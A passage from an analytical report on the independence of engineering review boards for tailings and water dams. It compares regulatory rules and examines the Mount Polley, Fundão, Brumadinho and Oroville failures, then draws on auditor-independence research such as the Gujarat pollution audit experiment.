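| Montana | The operator proposes members | The state can reject them, and replacements need the same approval | The operator | The design document and anything else members request | The operator and the state | Binding on the design; the panel must also approve later plans for corrective action |
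| British Columbia | The mine | The regulator sees members' qualifications | The mine | Largely left to the terms of reference | The mine; the regulator gets a signed annual summary | Advice |
| World Bank | The borrower | The Bank must find members acceptable | The borrower | Material on investigation, design, construction and start-up | The borrower, with a copy to the Bank | Advice, backed by the Bank's position as lender |

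Under all five sets of rules, the operator makes the first choice of reviewer and pays the bill. Requiring a regulator's approval can keep out people who are unqualified or have obvious ties to the operator, but it does little to prevent opinion shopping, in which an operator looks for a reviewer likely to give a favourable opinion. If a regulator would accept any of ten engineers for a panel of three, the operator can propose the three it expects to be most lenient, and the regulator would have no grounds to object. This matters most in Montana, where the panel has the most power and a lenient one could give a weak design a "conclusive" endorsement. ITRBs elsewhere only give advice.

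These rules make more difference to what happens after the review. Under the global standard, a mining company that receives an alarming report from its ITRB can keep it private, but in Montana the state would have it too.

### The dispute over operator-appointed boards

Campaign groups object to the global standard because it defines independence loosely and allows secrecy. Soon after its publication, a scorecard on MiningWatch Canada's website compared it with *Safety First*, guidelines that scientists, community groups and environmental organisations had issued a few weeks earlier. Earthworks, an American environmental group, also promotes these guidelines. The scorecard calls the standard's definition of independence poor because it excludes only people directly involved with the particular dam, and points out that the conflict-of-interest rule refers to best practices without defining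 them.

The scorecard argues that safety practices should be "non-competitive", meaning companies shouldn't treat them as trade secrets. It lists about a dozen kinds of document that operators could release in full instead of in summary, including ITRB reports, dam safety reviews and the Engineer of Record's reviews. It doesn't propose changing who appoints the boards.

Earthworks' *Global Benchmarking of Mining Waste Rules* (2025) criticises Montana's stronger rules on two points. It treats the state's review panel as a more subjective safeguard than the required operating manual, which the law describes more strictly. It also notes that small mines, which the law defines by the area of land they disturb, don't need a panel. The first point seems fair, because it is easier for a rule to specify what a manual must contain than to specify good judgement.

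The industry's case for choosing its own reviewers rests largely on cooperation. Gerritsen and colleagues argue that the guiding principle should be for the board, the operator and the Engineer of Record to work as a team, and they warn that an adversarial board will meet resistance. An engineer who expects a public reprimand rather than help may not mention a doubt about the foundation until the board asks. Gerritsen and colleagues would also leave the interpretation of recommendations mainly to the people who know the dam in detail, and they think the operator should look for members whose skills suit the dam and who can work together.

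The argument about skills is the weakest of these. Someone has to match the experts to the dam, but a regulator with competent engineers could do that, or could pick from a longer list that the operator supplies. The argument about candour is stronger, because a board depends heavily on what people tell it. Still, Montana Resources, which runs the Butte mine, kept briefing its panel for years under a law that requires the panel's reports to go to the state, and it put the 2025 report on its website. One mine is too little evidence to settle the question, and outsiders can't know what its engineers might have told a more private panel.

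Publication could also change what reviewers write, because a member who expects lawyers and journalists to read a report may use blander words and raise the most worrying points only in private. The Butte report repeatedly finds documents consistent with standard industry practice, which might reflect either good design or careful drafting. The global standard gives a narrower reason for limiting disclosure, to protect confidential commercial and financial information. That could justify removing a few passages from an ITRB report, but would hardly justify withholding all of it.

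Operators could meet much of the demand for disclosure without releasing the board's reports. The action tracker already lists the board's recommendations and shows which remain open and why. If a company published it, people living below a dam could see, for example, that the board had asked for a larger buttress three years earlier and that nobody had built it. Board members could still speak freely in their meetings, although they might word their recommendations more carefully.

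### Certification under the global standard

So far, outsiders have had to rely largely on the industry's own account of whether companies follow the standard. ICMM reported that 67% of its members' facilities fully conformed by August 2025, according to CIM Magazine's *ICMM reports two thirds of tailings facilities now in full conformance*. SME, an American society of mining engineers, notes that ICMM also provides the protocols members use to assess their progress.

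The Global Tailings Management Institute is meant to provide a more independent check. ICMM, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the Principles for Responsible Investment established it in January 2025. Companies that sign up will agree to have outside assessors audit and certify their dams. UNEP described the institute as a way to oversee conformance with the standard and work towards zero harm.

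The institute has moved slowly. Its first chief executive, Ed Toms, started in February 2026. At about that time, Canadian Mining Journal's *Global tailings institute advances toward certification rollout with leadership changes* listed appointing auditors and recruiting mining companies as tasks still to come. Toms told CIM Magazine that auditors were interpreting the standard differently, which makes companies harder to compare. The institute was creating a database to receive the auditors' reports and check them for compliance, and had formed a technical committee to write common protocols.

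Those protocols apparently remained unfinished in November 2026. The institute had planned a workshop in Denver on 8 November to report on its progress and hear from outsiders, but cancelled it six days before without explanation. Fourteen organisations, including Earthworks, MiningWatch Canada and Oxfam, responded with an open letter, *Civil Society Calls for Transparency and Independence* (Earthworks, 2026). They asked for a public timetable and for the institute to write its independence from the mining industry into its rules.

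Even when certification begins, it will test dams against the current standard. An auditor could confirm that an operator has an ITRB, that the board's members have signed conflict-of-interest statements, and that it reviews the required documents. A board could pass all these checks even if the Accountable Executive chose all its members and kept all its reports private, because the standard allows both.

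## What had outside reviewers done at the dams that failed?

Outside engineers had examined all four of the structures described here before they failed. Long public inquiries or court findings on Mount Polley and Fundão show in some detail what reviewers saw and what happened to their advice. Much of that advice concerned the factor of safety, which is the force resisting a slide divided by the force driving it. A slope with a factor below 1.0 fails. Designers usually want 1.3 or 1.5 because they never know the soil's strength exactly.

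### Mount Polley: many engineers, no board

The tailings dam at the Mount Polley mine in British Columbia broke without warning early on 4 August 2014. The province and two First Nations, the Williams Lake and Soda Creek Indian Bands, set up a panel of three engineers to find out why. The Independent Expert Engineering Investigation and Review Panel's *Report on Mount Polley Tailings Storage Facility Breach* (2015) traced the collapse to a layer of lake sediment from the ice age beneath the dam. The designers' site investigations had failed to show that the layer was continuous, or that it could give way under the weight of a growing dam. The mine had also built the outer slope much steeper than in the original design. The panel calculated that the dam would have held with the gentler slope.

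Mount Polley apparently had no standing review board, but outsiders had looked at the dam. The document list in the Government of British Columbia's *Chief Inspector of Mines' Investigation Report on Mount Polley* includes a 1995 request from the mines ministry for an independent review. A 2006 dam safety report listed ways the dam might fail, but the list was generic and not tied to the ground under this dam. In 2007 the engineering firm AMEC wrote a follow-up to the safety review, and in 2011 it became the dam's Engineer of Record. A reviewer who can later become the Engineer of Record has a reason to stay on good terms with the mine, though the later appointment doesn't show that this affected the 2007 document.

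Government engineers came closer to finding the problem. In 2001 an inspector urged the mine to install instruments that would detect movement in the lake sediments, and the mine did so within months. The ministry also questioned the strength of the sediments in one borehole log, and asked about raising the target factor of safety from 1.3 to 1.5. The Engineer of Record answered each query. The panel thought very highly of the ministry's engineers and took these exchanges as evidence that a regulator can do little to influence a design. The ministry carried out no geotechnical inspections from 2009 to 2011, while a manager's post was vacant, but the panel concluded that more inspections wouldn't have prevented the collapse.

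This was part of its case for review boards. A regulator and an Engineer of Record may disagree about a design and have no easy way to settle it, and an independent expert could help. The panel set four conditions for a board to work:

- The mine doesn't use it solely to get regulatory approval.
- The mine doesn't use it to shift liability onto the members.
- The board is free from outside influence and conflicts of interest.
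- Somebody makes sure that its recommendations lead to action.

The panel also wanted the board's reports to go to regulators as well as senior management, and to be available to others with a stake in the dam. The global standard that followed five years later requires neither.

It is unclear whether a review board would have prevented the failure at Mount Polley. A board might have asked for more boreholes. But the panel compared the undetected weak layer to a "loaded gun" that many experienced engineers had failed to notice, and a board reading the same borehole logs could have missed it too. There is a little evidence that engineers new to the dam could have helped. Ten days before the collapse, BGC, a firm due to take over as Engineer of Record, finished a design for the next raise. It included a buttress that, by the panel's calculation, would have prevented the failure. However, BGC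 may have been designing to a stricter target without suspecting the weak layer.

The panel didn't expect boards, or better practice generally, to be enough to prevent every failure. It counted seven failures in 4,095 years of dam operation in the province, or about one failure a year for every 600 active dams. At that rate, the province's 123 active dams would have about two failures a decade. To prevent them all, the province would need to cut the rate about a hundredfold. The panel thought this would also take different technology, such as filtering the water out of tailings and storing them nearly dry, so that a mistake by an engineer or a reviewer couldn't release a flood.

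### Fundão: a board that asked and advised

Samarco, a Brazilian iron ore company that BHP and Vale own jointly, had an external review board, but its Fundão dam still collapsed on 5 November 2015. The collapse killed 19 people and destroyed the village of Bento Rodrigues.

The dam held sandy waste, which drained fairly well, and slimes, which were much finer and held water. The design therefore kept the slimes at least 200 metres behind the crest. In 2009 construction defects ruined the drains at the base of the dam. Samarco replaced them with a blanket of gravel higher up, which allowed more of the sand to stay wet. Loose, wet sand can liquefy, meaning it suddenly loses nearly all its strength and flows. Over the next few years slimes also settled in places meant for sand. In late 2012 a concrete drainage tunnel under the left side of the dam turned out to be too weak to carry more weight.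 Samarco moved that stretch of the crest back by up to 150 metres and kept building.

The Fundão Tailings Dam Review Panel's *Report on the Immediate Causes of the Failure of the Fundão Dam* (2016) explains that the realigned stretch, known as the setback, stood on slimes. As the dam grew, the slimes squeezed out sideways, and the sand above them loosened until it liquefied. Evidence of what the review board knew about this comes mainly from a lawsuit by more than 600,000 Brazilian claimants, the High Court's *Município de Mariana v BHP Group (UK) Limited and BHP Group Limited* (2025).

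Samarco engaged its ITRB in 2009, after the drains failed. Andrew Robertson, a consultant who had audited its dams since the 1990s, had recommended one, and he joined it about two years later. Angela Küpper, from AMEC, chaired it. From April 2011 the board reported directly to Samarco's directors, which on paper is a stronger arrangement than the global standard requires today.

The board struggled to get information. In 2010 it lacked the construction records it needed for an assessment. In 2011 it raised concerns about when documents arrived and how little time it had to discuss them. In 2012 Samarco cancelled one of three planned meetings, so the board couldn't examine every structure and had to rely on presentations without full discussion.

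That October, as work on the setback began, the board asked for an explanation of the new alignment. Samarco had only a preliminary sketch. It hadn't consulted Pimenta de Ávila, the firm that designed the dam, and nobody had analysed whether the setback would be stable. Küpper and Robertson, who had asked for the information, couldn't attend the board's next meeting, in April 2013, after Samarco changed the schedule, and nobody pursued the question then or later.

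A few weeks afterwards, Robertson emailed a former BHP engineer who wanted him to audit the site. He wrote that Samarco had made poor use of the board, which he had found "ineffectual" before he joined, and that it was pushing its dams further than he thought appropriate. BHP's internal auditors received the email, and one suggested a formal finding that the board was ineffective. A colleague decided against it, partly because the board advised and didn't audit. Yet a BHP risk presentation from around January 2014 listed the board among the controls for preventing a dam failure, and described its members as experts who audited the dam at least three times a year.

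The board's advice became more urgent during 2014. In January it reported that the gravel blanket wasn't controlling the water on the left side, and it recommended more drains and faster work to fill in the setback. In February it repeated a request for all the existing soil tests. In July two design firms gave it conflicting factors of safety for a planned raise. One firm's figure was 1.42, and the other's were all above 1.5. The firms had assumed different soil strengths, and the board urgently called for new strength tests.

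On 27 August long cracks opened at the setback and water welled up at the foot of the dam. In November the board pointed out that the setback had put part of the dam on material that might be weaker. It told Samarco to fill in the setback as quickly as possible and, until then, to keep it less than 20 metres high and maintain the 200-metre strip of sand.

Samarco did some of this. It built a supporting bank the day after it found the cracks, installed instruments in September, and finished a new drain on the left side by August 2015. But the crews had to leave the setback open while they built the drain, so following one of the board's recommendations delayed another. Samarco kept raising the dam, and by the time of the last stability report the setback was 40 metres high, twice the board's limit. In December 2014, Samarco's directors saw slides showing that the strip of sand had narrowed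 to 130 metres.

The board was shrinking, and in June 2015 a BHP manager wrote that it was no longer effective because only one member had taken part in its latest inspection. Two months later, a BHP auditor called the board's role "of the utmost importance" and concluded that Samarco had the risk of a dam failure well under control. The board, which Samarco had largely sidelined, may therefore have done some harm by giving BHP, one of Samarco's owners, a reason not to look more closely.

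Samarco also had declarations of stability from VOGBR, an outside engineering firm. VOGBR issued one eight days after the cracks appeared, based on an inspection in July. It issued the last in August 2015, and the supporting report, dated two days before the collapse, didn't mention the cracks. VOGBR's analyses assumed that water could drain freely out of the tailings as the load increased, although seepage had shown for years that parts of the dam were saturated. The High Court called VOGBR's reports "seriously and obviously deficient". VOGBR was also one of the two firms studying the design of the next raise, so it was certifying a dam that it was helping to enlarge. Independence rules are supposed to catch this kind of tie, though it may not have affected the quality of the reports.

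BHP argued in court that nobody could have foreseen the collapse. Outside engineers had recommended improvements, but none had told Samarco to stop operating because the dam was about to fail, and the declarations of stability were up to date. Mrs Justice O'Farrell rejected this argument and held BHP liable. She found that the reports, taken together, clearly showed the need for a proper study of liquefaction, which Samarco's own risk assessments had listed as outstanding since 2012.

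On 6 May 2026, the Court of Appeal refused BHP permission to appeal (Solicitors Journal, *Município de Mariana v BHP*, 2026). Insurance Journal's *BHP Refused Permission to Appeal UK Judgment Over 2015 Brazil Dam Collapse* (2026) reported that BHP would continue to defend the case. A second trial, on causation and damages, will begin in April 2027 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026).

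BHP's argument still points to a weakness in the board's advice. In its January 2014 report, the board asked for more drains but also described the monitoring results as showing satisfactory stability. In November it set a height limit for the setback. A reader could infer from this that the board was worried about further raising, but the board did not say so. A director with ten minutes to read the report could have concluded that the dam needed only maintenance. The board also dropped its question about the setback, which two of its members had thought important enough to ask.

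### Brumadinho: a certificate for a dam with no visible faults

Vale's dam at the Córrego do Feijão mine near Brumadinho, also in Brazil, collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed 270 people. Vale had stopped adding tailings in 2016. Robertson, de Melo and colleagues (2019), in *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure*, found no sign of distress beforehand, even in drone video from a week earlier. (Peter Robertson, who chaired this panel, is not Andrew Robertson of Samarco's board.) The slope collapsed in under ten seconds. The dam was steep and full of water, and iron oxide had lightly cemented its loose tailings, making them stiff and brittle. The panel concluded that slow internal movement and heavy rain were enough to set off the collapse.

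A reviewer walking over this dam would have seen little to worry about. The best available warning was a calculation, so much depended on who did it and what result they were willing to accept.

In 2018 the outside reviewer was the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. It declared the dam stable in June and again in September. Its analysis gave a factor of safety of 1.09 for the case in which water can't escape quickly enough as the load changes. Brazilian prosecutors say that outside experts had advised Vale to require at least 1.3, and that Vale had replaced earlier consultants, Potamos and later Tractebel, when they wouldn't accept such a low margin. If so, this was a clear case of opinion shopping. A TÜV SÜD engineer told police that a Vale manager had asked him whether the firm would sign, and that he took the question as a threat to the firm's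 contract.

TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility and says its declarations complied with Brazilian law and technical standards. Vale says it relied on specialists and had no indication that the dam was about to fail. State prosecutors charged 16 people from the two companies with homicide in January 2020, and a federal court accepted charges in January 2023 after the case moved to the federal system. The account of pressure therefore rests largely on statements by prosecutors and witnesses, but it is much more direct evidence than the auditing studies because it concerns the signing of a declaration for a specific dam.

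Poor records would have hampered even an honest reviewer. After the collapse, Vale's directors set up the Independent Committee for Extraordinary Advisory on Dam Safety, made up of three outside engineers selected by a recruitment firm. Its *Final Report* (2021) describes an almost total absence in Brazilian mining of documents showing how dams were actually built. It also notes that a single dam often had a succession of designers, as the one at Brumadinho did. A new consultant on such a dam has to reconstruct its history from tests or trust what the mine's staff believe about it.

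### Oroville: inspections that missed the rock

At Oroville in California, the main problem was that people trusted what everybody already believed. The water dam's main spillway, a long concrete chute that carries excess water down the hillside, failed in February 2017. The damage and subsequent erosion at a second spillway led to the evacuation that prompted FERC to rewrite its inspection rules.

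The California Department of Water Resources, which owns the dam, had hired the independent consultants that FERC required, and state and federal regulators also inspected the dam. An independent forensic team reported in January 2018 that the chute's concrete had cracked above its drains soon after construction and that unusually large amounts of water had flowed from the drains. Staff at first thought this odd but soon came to regard it as normal, and they repaired the cracks when necessary. Construction records described poor, weathered rock under parts of the chute, but later reviewers generally assumed that the rock was sound.

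The consultants had inspected the spillway many times but hadn't reviewed the original design and construction records to see whether the chute would meet modern standards. The forensic team concluded that visual inspections were necessary but couldn't reveal such weaknesses on their own.

The owner chose and paid the consultants here too, but client pressure is not a very good explanation for what they missed, because government inspectors had no fee to lose and missed the same weakness. A reviewer who inherits five earlier reports that raise no alarm about the spillway is unlikely to spend a week in the archive without a reason, and FERC's rules didn't give one until they were rewritten.

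### Different failures need different protections

The table sets out what went wrong at each dam and which protection might have addressed it.

| What went wrong | Where | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| No standing board | Mount Polley | A board that could insist on more boreholes |
| The board didn't get the information it asked for | Fundão, 2012–13 | A right to documents, with construction on hold until they arrive |
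| The operator followed only part of the board's advice | Fundão, 2014–15 | Reports to a regulator with power to halt the raise |
| Commercial pressure on a certifier, on the prosecutors' account | Brumadinho | Somebody other than the operator choosing and paying the certifier |
| Independent reviewers didn't check old assumptions | Oroville | A duty to re-examine the original design, and enough paid time to do it |

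Changing how reviewers were appointed and paid would have addressed the problem at Brumadinho most directly, and might also have helped with VOGBR's declarations at Fundão. It seems less likely to have helped at Oroville. A state-appointed board at Fundão also seems less likely to have learned more about the setback if Samarco had still controlled the meetings and documents.

DeAngelo's two-step formula for audit quality also leaves out something that mattered at Fundão. Investors can act on a bad audit opinion themselves, by selling their shares. The people of Bento Rodrigues couldn't lower the water in the dam. For a safety board there is a third factor:

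Protection = P(discover) × P(report, if discovered) × P(operator acts, if told)

Suppose a board finds 80% of serious problems and reports 90% of those, but the operator fixes only a quarter of the reported problems. The board then gets 18% of the serious problems fixed. If it reported everything it found, that would rise only to 20%, but if the operator instead fixed three quarters of the reported problems, it would rise to 54%. These figures are invented, but the Fundão board was in a similar position in late 2014. It had noticed the wet sand and the setback and had told Samarco about both.

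### The dams that didn't fail

These four cases are included because the dams failed. They are useful for learning how review can go wrong, but we can't tell from them how often it does, or whether dams with boards are safer than dams without them. Nobody holds an inquiry when a board persuades a mine to flatten a slope and the dam then stands for fifty years. Most boards may be effective in this way, or most may be like Samarco's but review dams that happen to be stronger.

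A comparison of failure rates would be more informative, but failures are rare. If half of British Columbia's 123 active dams had boards, and a board halved the risk of failure, then at the historical rate the dams without boards would have about one failure every ten years and those with boards about one every twenty. Even over the 46 years that the Mount Polley panel studied, we would expect about five failures without boards and two or three with them, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Mines with boards probably also have larger dams and richer owners, which would make the comparison even harder to interpret.

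Hindsight also distorts the cases. Samarco's board wrote at least a dozen reports, advising on several dams, and the passages about the left side of Fundão stand out now because the collapse began there. Mrs Justice O'Farrell accepted that most engineers at the time couldn't have been expected to know about the particular mechanism that triggered it. She concluded that they should have recognised the danger of liquefaction anyway, and the cracks of August 2014 make this persuasive. It would be harder to say the same of the board's reports from 2012.

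Well-documented cases of a board averting a disaster are hard to find, but the Fundão judgment contains an example of advice that had an effect for a while. In November 2011 the board said Samarco's method of assessing risk was unsuitable for dams, where failures are rare and catastrophic and often have no simple cause. It recommended a method that examines each way a structure could fail. Samarco was using that method by August 2012, and the first results included a recommendation to study liquefaction. In July 2015 the study was still listed as in its initial phase.

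The evidence also depends on who commissioned it. The province and the First Nations set up the Mount Polley inquiry, but Samarco and its two owners commissioned the Fundão inquiry, and lawyers acting for Vale engaged the Brumadinho panel. The Fundão panel had full access to Samarco's files and staff, and nobody at the London trial challenged its main findings, so the owners' involvement doesn't seem to have compromised the engineering findings. It affected the panel's scope more, because the panel's task was to establish the immediate cause and, as CIM Magazine reported, the owners hadn't asked it to assign fault.

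Even the Mount Polley panel, which the mine didn't choose, never examined the relationship between the mine and its designers. It relied on interviews and documents, without formal legal procedures, and said it couldn't adequately assess management's part in the failure. The High Court could compare emails with official risk ratings and hear BHP's managers under cross-examination, so the board's unanswered request for the setback design mattered in its judgment, ten years after the collapse.

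## Does changing who picks and pays the reviewer change what is reported?

To find out whether how reviewers are appointed changes what they write, researchers have studied fields with thousands of similar inspections every year, because a single case like the 2018 review at Brumadinho can't be rerun with a certifier that Vale didn't choose. The best evidence is a field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

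### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an audit firm. The firm's staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure what comes out of the chimneys and drains, and send their report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

Under the scheme, the regulator recertifies each audit team every two years and can disqualify auditors who file false reports. A firm can't audit the same factory more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. One sign of this was the price. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the work should have cost about 40,000 at a typical textile mill, so some auditors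 evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. The researchers left 240 of them under the ordinary system and, working with the regulator, changed four things at the other 233:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
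- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of factories under the ordinary system, where the auditors didn't expect a check. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

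Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for airborne particles, with 73% just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit, so factories complying as cheaply as possible can't explain most of the auditors' readings there. Across all the pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

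The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still put 39% of particle readings in the suspicious band, compared with 14% when the colleges measured. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at the factories assigned to them than at those under the old system. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding auditors who were more honest.

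The factories with assigned auditors also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The fall was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. A few extreme readings in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which roughly halves when the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose.

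Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished offenders. When its own inspectors found pollution up to one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. It did so in more than 70% of cases when pollution was above ten times the limit. An honest report was therefore a serious threat only to the worst polluters.

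### Which part of the package worked?

The researchers had too few factories to test the four changes separately, and they expected some to fail on their own. If factories still chose their auditors, surprise checks would have to outweigh the business an auditor could win by being known as lenient. An auditor who was paid a higher fee but not checked could keep the extra money or pass some back to the factory. Auditors assigned at random but paid the old price would not have had enough money to do the work.

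Two findings give some evidence about the separate effects. The pollution that assigned auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. An audit firm's reports on factories under the ordinary system also became more accurate when the colleges had recently checked one of the firm's clients. The researchers didn't randomise either of these, so they are weaker evidence than the main results.

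Both pieces of evidence are about checking and rewarding auditors, and neither isolates the effect of taking the choice of auditor away from the factory. The experiment is strong evidence for independent appointment combined with checks, but it doesn't show how much a regulator would gain by appointing reviewers without checking their work.

### Choosing and paying in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can separate these powers more cleanly, though the stakes are small. In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) counted violations of independence directly in experimental markets and found fewer when investors, rather than managers, could hire and fire the auditor. *Does regulator designation of auditors improve independence?* reports a similar benefit when a regulator appointed the auditor, in an experiment with 81 Chinese auditors.

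A recent experiment goes further by separating choosing the auditor from paying them. In *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, Pensamiento and Valdés had participants play firms and auditors. Each auditor saw imperfect evidence about whether a firm's practices were good or bad, then reported them as one or the other. A firm gained from a good report, while a non-profit organisation gained from an accurate one. Some firms both chose and paid their auditor, some paid an auditor the experimenters had assigned at random, and some did neither.

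In the first study in Pensamiento and Valdés's online appendix, auditors gave a good report 74% of the time when the firm chose and paid them, 60% when it only paid them, and 64% when it did neither. A second study halved the financial advantage of being chosen, and the overall differences were no longer statistically significant. But when the evidence pointed to bad practices, auditors chosen by the firm still gave a good report 42% of the time, compared with about 20% in the other two groups. Firms also favoured more lenient auditors. Those who had given good reports more than 80% of the time won the better of the two available jobs in 65% of rounds, compared with 34–42% for stricter auditors.

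Payment by the firm made no detectable difference unless the firm also chose the auditor. The experiment had no group in which the firm chose the auditor and somebody else paid, so we can't tell whether choice alone would have made a difference. The participants were about 20 years old on average and had no professional licence to lose.

Pensamiento and Valdés also found that the lenient auditors didn't think better of the firms that had chosen them. The auditors seem to have understood the evidence and given a favourable report anyway, partly out of a sense of obligation. This conflicts with the experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, in which advisers seem to have believed their own biased valuations. It matters which account is right, because reviewers might tell a regulator in confidence that their report is too favourable, but only if they know it is.

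### Factories, garages and bond ratings

Outside the laboratory, payment seems to have some effect of its own. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large company carried out all the audits between 2004 and 2009, checking whether suppliers to international brands met rules on issues such as child labour, wages and fire safety. In audits of the same factory, auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid, or about 5.9 instead of 6.5.

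The brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so it is unlikely that factories volunteered to pay in the hope of an easy audit. The effect is modest, perhaps because the factories had little say over the auditor. However, nobody recounted the violations, as the colleges in Gujarat re-measured pollution, so Short and colleagues have to assume that a longer list of violations means a better audit, which is plausible but not certain.

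New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions, and owners choose the garage but the state fixes the fee. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. An owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a garage can earn far more from a loyal customer's repairs than from the test.

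Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by slightly less than a tenth of a percentage point. Because only 7% of cars failed, that is roughly one extra pass for every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The researchers allowed for the make, age and mileage of the cars. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and utilities, had no customers to lose, and they didn't become more lenient when there were other garages nearby. This suggests that competition for customers was why the other garages passed more cars.

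A fixed fee therefore doesn't remove the pressure if the client can take its business elsewhere. The garage study also suggests that the shortage of qualified dam experts may help them stay independent. An engineer in demand at many mines can lose one client without much harm, and a mine that dislikes her report will struggle to replace her. This protection would be weaker for routine stability certificates, which more firms can supply.

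Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to default on its bonds, so their work resembles a dam board's more than a chimney test does. Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read its ratings. In 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, four years after its rival Moody's, according to Jiang, Stanford and Xie's (2011) summary of their research. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, the researchers could compare S&P's ratings with Moody's during the years when only Moody's charged issuers.

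*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's when only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greater. This fits the idea that the new payer influenced the ratings. But the study compares S&P's ratings with another agency's opinion, so it can't show whether S&P had become too generous or had previously been too harsh.

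### Changing auditors on a schedule

Compulsory rotation still lets the client choose its auditor but limits how long it can keep the same one. Three former heads of the American securities regulator supported it when Congress was reforming auditing in 2002, but Congress didn't adopt it. The European Union has required it for listed companies since 2016, usually after ten years, though member states can allow longer.

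The evidence is mixed, and some of it is about whether auditors appear independent. *Auditor rotation and the appearance of independence* reports experiments comparing ordinary investors' confidence in an auditor when the company must change its audit firm every five years and when the firm only has to change the partner in charge. Confidence did not differ significantly between the two, but it was higher when the company had a strong audit committee, the group of directors that oversees the audit.

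The factory audits give some support for changing the individual auditors. Short and colleagues found that audit teams reported 4% fewer violations when at least one member had audited that factory before. Returning auditors may have become friendly with the managers or may have kept looking at the same things, and the data can't show which. Bringing in new people from the same firm would address both possibilities and cost less than changing firms.

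Gujarat's ordinary system limited an audit firm to three consecutive years with a factory, but auditors still filed false reports on a large scale. The factory also chose the next firm, which had the same reasons to please it. The global tailings standard's rule on dam safety reviews has the same weakness.

How much knowledge is lost when reviewers rotate depends on the work. A technician with the right instrument can measure a chimney's emissions on the first morning. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where an auditor needs a lot of time to learn about a client, assignments of more than a year may be better. If a new dam panel needs two years to understand a dam, it spends 40% of a five-year term learning, but 20% of a ten-year term.

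What reviewers report depends on their skill as well as their independence. In the factory audits, a team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the auditing company's courses would record about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. The study found smaller differences for who paid and for whether an auditor had visited before. A rotation rule that forced a mine to replace an excellent specialist with a mediocre one could easily do more harm than good.

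### From chimneys to dams

Pay for accuracy is the part of the package least likely to work for a safety board, because the board's judgements are hard to check. The colleges in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again ten days later, but nobody can measure the chance that a dam will fail next year, and a dam that stands for another twenty years doesn't prove that a lenient reviewer was wrong. A bonus for every year without a failure would mostly reward luck. A bonus for agreeing with a second panel would encourage both panels to give the conventional answer, which was wrong at Mount Polley.

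Random checks could still work for the parts of a review that have definite answers. A second engineer could check whether the soil strengths in a stability analysis match the laboratory results, or whether all the known damage is listed in the report. At Fundão, such a check would probably have shown that VOGBR had not mentioned the cracks.

Re-examining a random sample of reviews might also change the reviewer's incentives. In the invented example from earlier, reporting a problem had an expected cost of $400,000, while silence carried a 2% chance of a $5 million loss, an expected cost of $100,000. Suppose a regulator re-examined a random 20% of reviews and caught half of the omissions. The chance of exposure would rise to about 12% and the expected cost of silence to about $600,000, making reporting cheaper. But many omissions would look like honest differences of judgement, and the penalty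 for those would be much smaller. If it were $1 million, the expected cost of silence would be only about $120,000, and silence would again be cheaper.

The findings on selection seem more likely to carry over, because opinion shopping doesn't require anyone to know the truth. It only requires operators to know which reviewers are easy to satisfy, and reviewers to know that this affects who gets the work. The pressure may even be greater in dam review, where leniency is harder to prove. The bond ratings and the laboratory experiment suggest that clients' influence is strongest in doubtful cases. If so, letting owners choose their own boards would most benefit the owners of questionable dams and most endanger the people living below them.

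Random assignment would need some adjustment for dams, because a panel for an upstream tailings dam in an earthquake zone needs particular expertise, whereas the audit firms in Gujarat were largely interchangeable. A regulator or another third party could list the engineers qualified for that type of dam and choose from the list, at random if it was long enough. The operator could probably go on paying, since paying reviewers without choosing them had a small effect in the factory audits and none in the laboratory, but somebody else should set the fee. The price of an audit in Gujarat was too low to cover the measurements, and a dam board with money for only two days on site will have to accept much of what it hears without checking it.

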